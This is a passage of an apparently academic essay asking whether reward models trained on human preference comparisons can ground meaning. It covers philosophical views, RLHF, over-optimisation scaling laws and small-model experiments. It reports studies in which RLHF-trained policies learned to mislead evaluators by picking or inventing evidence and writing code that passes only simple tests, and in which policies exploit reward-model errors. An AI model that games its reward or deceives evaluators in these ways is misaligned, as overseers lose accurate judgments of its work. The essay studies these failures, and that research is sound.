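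Gubelmann also changes the octopus story. O now listens to two more islanders, C and D, who have become experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. After listening long enough, O can give A good advice, although it has never seen a stick. Gubelmann cites Sahlgren and Carlsson, who observed in 2021 that very few people could advise someone being attacked by a bear, and nobody concludes that the rest don't understand English. Good advice about the bear is therefore a poor test of whether someone has connected the word "stick" with sticks.

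If meaning lies in norms, comparisons could matter more, because each label works as a correction. But few of the norms that raters apply are norms of language. "A fresh egg floats" is correct English but false, and a rater who rejects it is applying the norm that people should say only what is true. Even then, what a reward model learns about eggs depends on whether its raters insist on truth and know enough to recognise it.

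Philosophers disagree about how much this later training matters, and *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) compares two of their views. Ruyant holds that the norms towards which developers tune a language model determine what it represents. Grindrod thinks the tuning is too marginal to determine whether a system's states are about anything, since models produce apparently meaningful text without it. Reynolds thinks both could be right, because Ruyant is explaining what makes an output appropriate and Grindrod is explaining what makes it meaningful. Neither view settles whether the raters' feedback brings a model closer to the facts.

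A third view explains reference by the history of a word. Someone who knows of Canberra only from a novel still refers to the city when she asks where it is, because the novelist used the name for the city and had learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to people who had been there. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's training text belongs to such chains, so the model's words can refer too. Reynolds recounts their closing example, a man called Izzy who has lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a text screen. On their view, Izzy's words refer to things he has never encountered.

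If a word's history of use determines what it refers to, comparisons add almost nothing, because "egg" already referred to eggs before anyone rated a reply. This view is also hard to apply to a reward model, which outputs a number rather than words. The words in the replies may refer to things, but the policy wrote them. If anything in the reward model is about eggs, it has to be an internal state of the network, and we can't tell which state from the history of the word "egg".

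Suppose Australia moved its capital and nobody mentioned this on Izzy's screen. Izzy would go on calling Canberra the capital, and he would still be referring to Canberra. Reynolds concludes that a system's words can refer to a thing even if no change in that thing can correct what the system says about it.

### The vector grounding argument

Human preferences are central to Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about internal states in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026). A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes further vectors from these. The problem is how any of these vectors could be about eggs, rather than just related to other vectors, unless a person interprets them that way.

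In a 2025 draft of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Four of them connect one representation with another, such as a word with a mental image or a database entry, which leaves open how the image or entry connects with the world. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation with the thing it is about. They say that relations among words may be enough for "and", but not for most words.

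They discuss Bender and Koller's definition of meaning under communicative grounding, another of the five kinds, and set communicative intent aside. So if their argument succeeds, it shows that a system can have states that are about eggs, but not that it can work out what a speaker wants to convey by mentioning eggs. It would still weaken premise 2's support for premise 4, because a learner with such states would have some connection with the things that intents are about.

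The argument sets two conditions for referential grounding. First, a state must carry information about the thing it refers to, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. The link can be long and indirect. Second, the state must have persisted because it carried this information. This condition comes from a theory of biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is pumping, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. Having a function makes error possible. Certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge.

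Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models meet the first condition because the world shaped what people wrote in the training text. The second condition is harder to meet. In pretraining, success means predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious that a model's internal states persist because they carry information about anything except text. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that pretraining may be enough in narrow domains. Their example is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that track the position on the board, and when researchers altered those states, its predictions changed to match the altered position.

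Training on preferences meets the second condition more directly. Suppose judges compare replies and choose solely by which has more truth and fewer falsehoods. Developers then adjust the policy to make the chosen replies more likely, without a separate reward model. Internal states that help the policy produce true replies persist because they carry information about the world, so tracking the world becomes their function. The policy doesn't have to be right every time, because a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it.

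Grindrod had objected to an earlier version that such a marginal procedure could hardly give a model's states their content, since it isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since a simple organism can have states that are about its surroundings, while a system with impressive output might have none. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the related claim that pretraining on ordinary text does not make truth the standard of correctness for a model's internal states, but fine-tuning for truthfulness can, and those states can then be beliefs.

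### Truth or approval

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is about the policy, but the same reasoning applies to a reward model. Its internal states persist through training if they help to predict the raters' choices. A high score could therefore represent either "this reply is true" or "raters will approve of this reply". Both interpretations fit the training data equally well as long as raters always choose true replies, but only the second fits when they choose a false one.

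In the earlier example, 70% of raters prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. If an internal state of the reward model is active for "Sydney" and raises its score 0.85 above the score for "Canberra", the average loss on these comparisons is 0.61. If the state is instead active for "Canberra" and raises its score by the same margin, the average loss is 0.95. Training therefore favours a state that tracks approval over one that tracks the truth. If what a score represents depends on what training selected for, the score represents approval.

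However, an internal state can have a different function from the score it contributes to. Hearts persisted because they helped animals survive, but their function is to pump blood. In the same way, a state that tracks truth could persist because a reply's truth helps to predict whether raters will choose it. If raters choose the true reply in 95 out of 100 factual comparisons and a popular falsehood in the other five, a state that tracks truth predicts 95 of the choices, while one that tracks what most people believe predicts all 100. The second state has the advantage if the network can form it, and it probably can, because popular falsehoods are often repeated in pretraining text. But the two states do equally well on the 95 comparisons where raters choose the true reply, so a network may well use both.

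One could also say that a reward model represents truth because its developers built it to recognise true replies. On this view, a high score for "Sydney" is a malfunction, just as a thermometer that reads five degrees too high is still measuring temperature, but badly. This bases the model's function on its developers' intentions, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show that a model's states can be about the world regardless of how anyone interprets them. Their own description is ambiguous. They write that the tuned states help a model produce outputs that "satisfy human preferences for truthfulness", which could mean true replies or replies that people who value truth accept.

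If what a model's states are about depends on its history, the reasons behind the labels also matter. Suppose one team's raters look up every answer, another team's raters choose whichever answer sounds familiar, and the two teams happen to produce identical labels. If the training is otherwise the same, the two reward models will have identical weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a network that happened to have the same weights as a fine-tuned model, but had only been pretrained, would lack the grounding that fine-tuning supplied. By the same reasoning, only the first team's reward model would have states that are about truth, although both models would give every reply the same score. Developers can ignore this difference in content, but they can't ignore how raters choose answers, because the two methods would normally produce different labels and therefore different scores.

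Real raters probably fall somewhere between these two teams. *Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws. According to the paper, people say they want accurate AI, but their feedback favours the reply that feels right given what they already believe. The paper considers asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false, but calls this only a partial improvement. It instead recommends making accuracy a separate objective, measured by means such as forecasting scores.

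Developers can also change what determines the label. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes two ways to label comparisons without human raters. In the first, the preferred reply is the one whose claims agree better with reference texts, so "Canberra" is preferred if the reference text is right. A reward model trained on these labels would track agreement with the references. Such agreement is closer to truth than popularity is, but it differs from truth wherever the references are wrong. In the second, the preferred reply is the one whose claims a model is more confident about. This may pick out true replies if the model's confidence is well calibrated, but nobody checks the claims against anything outside the model.

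Reynolds points out that approval is a fact about the world, so a model that predicts it correctly is tracking something real, even if developers wanted it to track something else. His clearest example is flattery, in which a policy accurately tracks what raters like to hear but makes false statements. Similarly, the reward model in the Sydney example represents the raters correctly but gives the wrong answer about Australia. Whether it tracks capitals or eggs depends on how closely approval follows the facts about them.

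### Whether borrowed contact counts

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) argues that training on human feedback cannot supply referential grounding. The article came out in 2026, in a journal issue dated 2023, and responds to the 2025 draft. He begins with the frog, an example that fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory very well. When a fly crosses a frog's view, cells in the frog's eye fire and its tongue strikes. Frogs whose cells fired at shadows or pellets went hungry, and over many generations the frogs that reliably tracked flies survived. The cells therefore have the function of indicating flies.

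Cojocariu says that this explanation works because the frog deals with flies directly, the standard of success comes from its own needs, and mistakes can kill it. None of this is true of a language model, which learns from text and succeeds by producing language that meets a standard set by raters. He accepts that raters have contact with the world and that their judgments bring factual standards into training. But the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. In his view, its connection to the world is borrowed from the raters.

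The frog example also helps explain why a reward model's scores represent approval better than they represent truth. Striking at pellets that look like flies never helped the frog's ancestors, because pellets didn't feed them. But when raters choose a false reply, giving it a high score lowers the loss just as it would for a true one. Training therefore reinforces high scores for popular falsehoods, much as evolution reinforced striking at flies.

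The objection is also about timing. The frog's cells fire because a fly is there now, and they stop when it leaves. A language model's states depend on the facts only through what people wrote about them in the past. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon associate "outside" with a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until developers train it on new text from Mars.

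Comparisons could correct the model without anyone writing about Mars, a possibility that Cojocariu doesn't discuss. If the settlers rate pairs of replies, they will reject the suggestions to step outside, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn to give these suggestions low scores. The raters' contact with Mars therefore affects the scores, but the labels would look much the same if the settlers simply disliked exercise. And if the settlers later built a dome with breathable air, the reward model would go on penalising the same advice until developers retrained it on new comparisons. As Reynolds notes, once training is over, a new fact can't correct a model unless something connected to the model supplies that fact.

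The best response to the charge that the connection is borrowed is that people also borrow such connections through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts still refer to it because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière made this argument in their 2025 draft, before Cojocariu's objection appeared. They repeated it in a 2026 blog post, using quarks and ancient cities as examples, but accepted that a language model's complete dependence on people's contact with the world makes it substantially different from animals.

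The response shows that an indirect link can support reference, but it answers only part of the objection. People who have never encountered uranium have handled other metals and can understand uranium partly by comparison, whereas a reward model has no direct encounters to build on. The uranium example also concerns the first condition, carrying information, while Cojocariu's main complaint is about the second, the history of selection.

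But people also learn from standards that others apply. Suppose a pupil writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, loses a mark, and writes "Canberra" the next time. He changed his answer because a teacher disapproved of it, and the teacher may never have been to Australia, but his new belief is still about Canberra. So a state can be about the world even if another person's approval shaped it. It would be different if the teacher had marked answers by their handwriting. Similarly, Reynolds holds that raters' feedback corrects a model towards the facts only if their judgments draw on something that depends on the facts, such as records, tool results or the outcomes of actions.

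Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from great skill with words. If he is right, experiments on trained models cannot settle whether the raters' contact with the world is enough to give a reward model reference, but they can still show whether the model's approval depends on the facts.

### Raising approval without raising correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train policies to win human approval on tasks with known right answers. In one task, a policy received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average. The policies had about 7 billion parameters,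 which was small even for 2024.

The researchers used three sources of reward, only one of which was a reward model trained on comparisons. Those comparisons were votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. A second reward model imitated people's judgments of single answers and the arguments for them. There weren't enough human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this method because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average.

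New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
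|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, votes between two replies | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of single answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last column compares items the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that its mistakes became more convincing. On the questions, the trained policies selected misleading evidence or made it up, and built consistent arguments for false answers.

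These results fit the idea that a reward model's scores represent approval. The reward model trained on votes led the policy to outputs that new people approved of more often, so it had learned something about approval that applied beyond the original voters. It didn't lead the policy to more correct answers, but this is weaker evidence that it had learned nothing about correctness, because a small policy may have been unable to answer more of the questions correctly. In that case, the policy could raise its score mainly by arguing more persuasively, even if the score also depended partly on truth.

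The error rates also show that evaluators can have a text in front of them and still have little contact with it. Guessing at random between two answers would be wrong half the time. The evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time before the policies were trained for approval, and 58.5% of the time after one of the training runs. But these are not the error rates of the labels in the training data. The Chatbot Arena votes came from people judging replies to their own prompts, and the people whose judgments trained the second reward model had no time limit. These people may have judged the replies they saw reasonably accurately, but they might have been less accurate on the more persuasive replies the policy later learned to write.

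*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that raters under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and recommends asking them to rate qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately. A label for accuracy alone would be close to the one in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, as long as the raters had the time and the means to check the answers.

The programming task shows that raters can run a program and still test too little of its behavior. The students could run the code, so their verdicts could depend on what it did. But their verdicts correlated more strongly with passing the two simplest tests (0.59) than with passing all of them (0.49). The trained policy wrote programs that passed the simple tests but failed others, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. A reward model trained on verdicts like these could learn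 how a program handles small, ordinary inputs, but would learn much less about how it handles large or unusual inputs, which the students seldom tried.

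## How a reward model differs from a language model as a learner

Not all of the differences between a reward model and Bender and Koller's octopus favour the reward model. The octopus knew no English when it first tapped the cable, whereas a reward model is pretrained on text before it gets its first comparison. The reward model then learns from far fewer labels than there were words in its pretraining text, and it only has to judge replies, not write them. Some automated judges also take in more than text.

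### What a reward model inherits

A reward model's preferences can come partly from the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons, starting from different language models. Among replies to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". So a reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" may not show that its raters cared more about freedom.

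To find out how general this was, the researchers had ten leading reward models built on Gemma or Llama score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to 54 questions of this kind. They used psychologists' word lists for two groups of values, agency (which includes success and ability) and communion (which includes love and friendship). When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The original language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

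Training on comparisons reduced the difference but did not always remove it. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Roughly 100,000 comparisons brought the Gemma and Llama versions close together, but both still differed from models built on Qwen, another family of language models. The researchers trained only a limited set of added weights, which may have preserved more of the original model than full training would. But the ten public models, whose developers used a variety of methods, differed in the same way.

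Starting from a pretrained language model makes the reward model's task much easier than the octopus's, but it makes the scores harder to interpret, because part of any score comes from the pretraining text and not from the raters. If Bender and Koller are right about pretraining, the reward model inherits only knowledge of form. Comparisons would then have to connect this knowledge to the world, and it isn't obvious that they can do more than reweight it.

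If developers train only the final linear layer, labels can only change how much each of the network's existing features counts. Developers usually train the lower layers too, so labels can also change the features, and even correct them. For example, the learner who knows a town only from a guidebook may have one that wrongly puts the mill east of the harbour. If raters who live in the town keep preferring the reply "The mill is west of the harbour", the learner can move the mill on its map, making the map more accurate than the guidebook.

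A learner cannot determine from any comparison between two texts whether the whole map of the town is a mirror image, because reversing both the map and the words leaves the raters' preferred replies true. So if referential grounding requires distinguishing west from east, comparisons alone can't supply it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory requires only that a state that already carries information about the town persist because it carries that information, and reweighting may be enough for that.

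### How little the labels contain

A label recording which of two replies a rater preferred contains at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to one yes-or-no question. It usually provides less than that about which reply is better. If raters pick the better reply 75% of the time, each label provides 1 − H₂(0.75), or about 0.19 bits. Recording the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale would raise the maximum to three bits, but developers usually discard the strength before training.

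The larger of the two data sets that Christian and colleagues drew on has about 850,000 comparisons. At one bit each, its labels take up about 106 kilobytes. Large language models such as Llama learn from about 10 trillion words, according to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025). Even if each word taught the model only one bit, pretraining would supply about 12 million times as much information as the labels. The replies being compared also contain many words, but the usual loss does not train the reward model to predict them.

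Labels that carry little information could still add meaning to what a model learned from text, because how useful a bit is depends on what the learner already has. Suppose pretraining has left the network with a million candidate rules for how raters choose, such as "the friendlier reply wins" or "the reply whose catapult throws farther wins". If each label were errorless and ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 comparisons would identify the right rule. With labels that carry 0.19 bits each, it would take at least about 106, which is still far smaller than 850,000. A learner without any such candidates could memorise every label and still have no basis for scoring a reply it hadn't seen.

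Experiments with small models support the view that a model must first learn some language from text before feedback can improve it. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a larger language model grade a small model's stories and used the grades as rewards. Feedback hardly helped a model pretrained on 20 million words. It took between 20 and 50 million words of pretraining before feedback helped, and the models that gained most had been pretrained on 90 or 200 million. Stöpler and colleagues tried four times to train a model from scratch with rewards, and the reward never rose, even though they alternated this training with ordinary text prediction.

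The small number of bits is therefore a weak objection to reward models, though it does limit what a model can learn from the labels. The labels can select among rules that pretraining made available, or adjust them, but they can't contain a description of the world comparable to the text's. If a reward model knows how catapults work, nearly all of the detail must have come from pretraining.

### Ranking catapult instructions

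The octopus fails when it has to compose a useful reply. A reward model never composes anything, so its failure doesn't follow from the octopus's. Suppose A asks how to make her catapult throw farther and receives two replies:

- "Lay the plank across the log, put the coconut on the longer end and pull the other end down."
- "Lay the plank across the log, put the coconut on the shorter end and pull the other end down."

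The replies differ in one word, which determines whether the catapult is useful. Suppose the plank is three metres long and rests on the log one metre from one end. As the plank tips, each end moves at a speed proportional to its distance from the log. If A pulls her end down at 3 metres per second, a coconut on the longer end moves at 6 metres per second and one on the shorter end at 1.5. Ignoring air resistance, a coconut launched at 45 degrees and speed v lands v²/g away, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The coconut therefore travels about 3.7 metres with the first reply and 23 centimetres with the second.

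A reward model could rank this pair correctly without this calculation, simply because "longer" appears near "throw" and "farther" more often than "shorter" does in the pretraining text. Two changes to the example would expose this shortcut. In the first, A complains that her coconuts are landing on B's roof and asks how to throw them less far, so "shorter" is the right word. In the second, one reply says the log should be nearer to A's hands and the other says it should be nearer to the coconut, so neither "longer" nor "shorter" appears. A reward model that ranks all these pairs correctly probably uses something like the rule relating the log's position to the coconut's speed.

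Even this rule is available in text, and a reward model could apply it reliably without being able to tell which end of an actual plank was longer. To rank the instructions, the model therefore needs relations among words that match the relations among planks, logs and coconuts, but it doesn't need contact with those objects. This fits Bender's concession that a learner could get far by combining the structure of language with a small toe hold, though ranking text may not require the toe hold.

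Ranking is also easier because a guess is right half the time. Suppose that a full set of instructions contains ten independent choices between two words, and that the catapult works only if all ten are right. Only one of the 1,024 possible versions works, so a speaker who guesses will almost certainly fail. But a judge that ranks every pair correctly can lead the same speaker to the working version in ten comparisons, one for each word. Developers use reward models in this way to improve a policy that can already produce many candidates but depends on the reward model to get the decisive words right.

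### When a policy searches for high scores

That dependence creates a problem that the octopus didn't have. Training a policy against a reward model amounts to a search for replies that score high, and some score high because the reward model is wrong about them. If the reward model relies on the word "longer", the policy will learn to recommend the longer end even to someone whose coconuts are landing on a roof.

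A reward model that ranks ordinary pairs well can still often pick a bad reply from a large set. Suppose 1% of a policy's replies are bad ones that the reward model scores above everything else, and that it ranks all other replies perfectly. On two randomly chosen replies, it is right about 98% of the time. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that it keeps a bad reply is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 15% for N = 16 and 63% for N = 100.

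Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this goes. Collecting human judgments at every stage would be expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the raters. It labelled comparisons, smaller "proxy" reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers then selected or trained replies to score highly on a proxy. As they did so, the gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N, the gain in the gold score followed

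gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are numbers fitted to the results. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and has vanished at twice that distance.

Larger policies started out better and gained less than smaller ones, but over-optimised by about the same amount. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy raised the proxy score reached at a given distance, but did not measurably improve the gold score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that larger proxies and more data did help in the study.

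How much more data helps is the subject of the newest measurements, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their mathematical model, the quality of each possible reply is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which a fraction p suit any given prompt, so the best a policy can do is pick the best of about 2pM replies. The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 ln n) above the average. A policy that may move only a distance K from its starting point faces a similar ceiling, which gives

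gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

If p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons limit the gain to 4.2 standard deviations, and ten times as many raise that limit to 4.7. Letting the policy move farther than ln(1 + 2pM) from its starting point can't raise the limit, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and had them choose among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. √(log M) had a clearer advantage in the tests with larger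 proxies.

The gold model in this experiment is also a reward model that reads only text, so the experiment measures a proxy's mistakes against another model's scores rather than against how catapults behave or what people want. The study by Wen and colleagues, in which approval rose while correctness barely changed, is better evidence about people.

Over-optimisation counts against treating a reward model's ability to rank replies as a substitute for the understanding that the octopus lacks, but it doesn't show that the reward model has learned no meaning. A person who understands every word of a false reply can still approve it, and a policy that searched long enough for replies to please that person would probably find many false ones. The measurements do show that the scores are reliable only for replies similar to those in the comparisons, and training moves the policy away from those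 replies.

### Judges that run code, search or view images

Premise 3 is that the learner's training data contain only form. Some judges clearly take in more than form, because they can run a program, search the web or look at an image before giving a verdict. Such a judge may be a language model with tools instead of a network that outputs a single score, but developers can still use its verdicts as rewards.

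Suppose the judge of the catapult instructions can enter the measurements into a simulator. For the original pair of replies, it gets 3.7 metres for one and 23 centimetres for the other, and its verdict no longer depends on how often "longer" appears near "throw". The verdict also depends on current facts. If A saws a metre off the plank and somebody enters the new length, the verdict can change without new comparisons. This partly answers Cojocariu's objection that a model's states depend on the facts only through what people wrote in the past.

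Tools give the judge different kinds of evidence. Running a program shows what the program does, much like the unit tests that Bender and Koller accept as partial grounding. A web search can correct an outdated fact, but it returns more text, so the judge relies on whoever wrote it. An image can show something that nobody has put into words, such as which end of this particular plank is longer. A learner could use photographs of the town, paired with sentences about what is on the left and right, to check whether its map is a mirror image.

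It matters whether a judge has these inputs during training or only afterwards. If it learned from text alone and got its simulator later, premise 3 is still true of its training. It has to rely on what it learned from text to decide what to type into the simulator and to interpret the result. If Bender and Koller are right, it would only be manipulating symbols in both steps, though its verdicts would be more accurate.

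Contact with the world does not guarantee understanding. A short script can run square(3) and check that the result is 9. Its verdict depends on what the program does, but the script doesn't understand squaring. A reward model can also receive an image and not use it. If the wording of the replies is enough to predict which one raters prefer, training provides little pressure to learn from the image.

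There is some evidence that training on images doesn't automatically help. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results of an annual competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words. Two models that the organisers trained on text and captioned images averaged 29.9 and 31.1 on the language tests, while a GPT-2 model trained on text alone averaged 36.2. The two models trained with images had to use image features that the organisers supplied, which may have held them back, and all three were language models, not judges. Still, the result is a reason to test what a judge learns from images instead of assuming it.

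### Rewards for being understood

Whether a listener understood what the speaker meant would be a more direct signal than a preference label, and it is close to the success notes that Bender and Koller exempt from their argument. Several teams have used rewards of this kind to train small language models, mainly to study how children learn. These experiments train models to produce language rather than to judge it as a reward model does, but they show what such rewards can add to learning from text.

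Stöpler and colleagues set up a game with two models. The speaker reads a passage and writes a summary. The listener sees only the summary and answers a question about the passage. The speaker's reward is the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one. The listener had already learned to answer questions and did not change during the game. Before training the speaker, the researchers checked that scrambling the text or deleting parts of it made the listener do worse. But removing common words such as "the" and "of" made little difference, so the reward gave the speaker only a weak incentive to write grammatically.

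When the speaker was a pretrained model, its reward rose. Its summaries also grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%, and became more similar to the passage. The speaker communicated more successfully largely because it left less out. A strong length penalty produced telegraphic summaries without function words. Grammar did not improve in any version, either in the summaries or on BLiMP, a test of whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Training lasted only 240 steps, and the model's BLiMP score was close to chance from the start.

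The story experiment by Mayer Martins and colleagues had a more encouraging result. The student, a small GPT-2 model, continued a fairy-tale opening, and a Llama model graded each story for readability, coherence and creativity. After training on this feedback, a student pretrained on 90 million words got better grades than one pretrained on 500 million words without feedback. The researchers conclude that one million words of input during feedback were equivalent to 410 million words of ordinary pretraining. However, the same Llama model provided both the rewards and the final grades, so the student may partly have learned to produce what Llama grades highly. The student also generated about 20 million words during the feedback training.

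A separate test suggests that something besides taste changed. Each question describes objects being moved between boxes and gives five possible answers for what a box contains at the end. The score of the student with the most pretraining rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, perhaps because a coherent story requires keeping track of who has what. This test does measure content, but the gain is small, and most of the other language tests showed no change.

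Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on conversations between children and caregivers, and then on 18,000 comparisons. Each comparison paired the child's actual reply, which was preferred, with a random utterance by a child. This second stage raised the model's accuracy on new pairs of the same kind from 64.3% to 68.4%. Its score on a test of world knowledge stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, and its grammar scores fell slightly. When the researchers instead rewarded replies for resembling a larger model's replies or being rated highly by that model, accuracy on the dialogue pairs fell.

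In Padovani and colleagues' comparisons, the label records only which reply followed in the transcript, not a rater's choice. A model trained to predict the transcript would learn this anyway. The data set therefore has the format of human preferences but contains nothing beyond form. The improvement shows that rearranging text into comparisons can make a pattern easier to learn.

Feedback may also teach things that examples don't. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan and colleagues (2025) found that a small model gained little from a teacher's example replies unless it also kept receiving preference feedback. They suggest that examples show suitable replies but not when and why to use them.

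On broad tests, the benefits of interaction have been modest. In the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, a text-only GPT-2 model averaged 36.2. Of two models of the same design that learned with a teacher's help, the one trained on corrections and preferences averaged 37.3 and the storytelling model averaged 37.6. The best text-only model, which had a different design, reached 43.5. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announced that the competition would no longer have a separate track for interaction, partly because few teams had entered it. They also wrote that no interactive entry had outperformed the entries in the text-only track with the same limit of 100 million words. However, the storytelling model did beat that track's two prize winners, which averaged 36.6 and 35.5.

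In all these experiments, the feedback came from a language model or from the text itself. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) instead trained reward models on human reactions, to predict how caregivers had responded to what children said. They then used those models' scores to train small language models that had read only speech addressed to children. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of feedback added to or subtracted from the estimated probability that an utterance was grammatical.

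| What the reward model predicted | After 1 million words of pretraining | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Caregiver asks for clarification, as in "what?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Caregiver acknowledges the utterance, as in "okay" | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Caregiver responds with warmth | −3.8 | −3.1 |
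| Caregiver stays on the child's topic and meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

None of these rewards consistently improved the models' scores on BLiMP or on a similar test with a child's vocabulary. A reward that directly targeted grammatical errors did, so the method can improve these scores. Liu and colleagues therefore leave open whether the models learned any new grammar or only made more frequent use of grammatical patterns they already had.

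The kind of feedback most closely related to meaning made the learner's grammar worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that caregivers often repeat a child's faulty sentence in a correct form while keeping the child's meaning. A reward model that learns to predict such responses may then give high scores to faulty sentences. The caregivers' responses showed that they had understood the children, but the learner could not tell from a single number whether it was being rewarded for its meaning or its grammar.

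The same feedback led the models to use more content words and a more varied vocabulary, which might help a child communicate. The experiment couldn't show whether it helped the models communicate, because they generated their test utterances from only a start-of-sentence marker, with no question to answer or particular message to express.

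## What trained reward models respond to

Experiments on a trained reward model can show which changes to a prompt or reply move the score, but not that the model has referential grounding, because text alone may be enough to rank replies correctly, as with the catapult instructions. Failures are more informative, because if the score changes with a reply's length or layout while the content stays the same, the labels did not force the model to use meaning.

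Bender and Koller cite tests of entailment and argument comprehension in which BERT relied on surface cues, and this is the pattern to look for in reward models. Niven and Kao found that BERT's high score on a test of argument comprehension fell to chance once they added negated versions of the items, so that words such as "not" no longer predicted the answer. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT did worse than chance at judging entailment when the word overlap between two sentences suggested the wrong answer.

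### Correct but plain, wrong but polished

RM-Bench, which Yantao Liu and colleagues released in 2024, tests reward models for this pattern. Each prompt has a correct reply and one with a subtle error, and both replies come in three versions, one short, one long, and one long with headings and lists. In the hardest pairs, the correct reply has the plainer style. A leading reward model of the time picked the correct reply in only 46.6% of these pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

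Newer reward models do much better. According to their developers, the best models in the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 family average above 90% on RM-Bench. The average covers three equally weighted levels of difficulty, so even with perfect scores on the two easier levels, a model would need more than 70% on the hardest pairs, which a model that mostly went by style could not reach. The 2024 result therefore reflects the data and models of that year more than comparisons in general, though a critic of text-only learning could see it as a repeat of BERT's failure, since the labels had taught the model to recognise polish.

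RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, offers four replies to most prompts, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 models scored above 80%. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) asked 13 small language models to rate each reply to 1,313 of the benchmark's prompts. On average, the models picked the best reply only 17.3% of the time. These were general chat models, not trained specifically as reward models, so the contrast suggests that small models don't automatically learn to judge replies by learning to write them.

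### Removing or swapping the prompt

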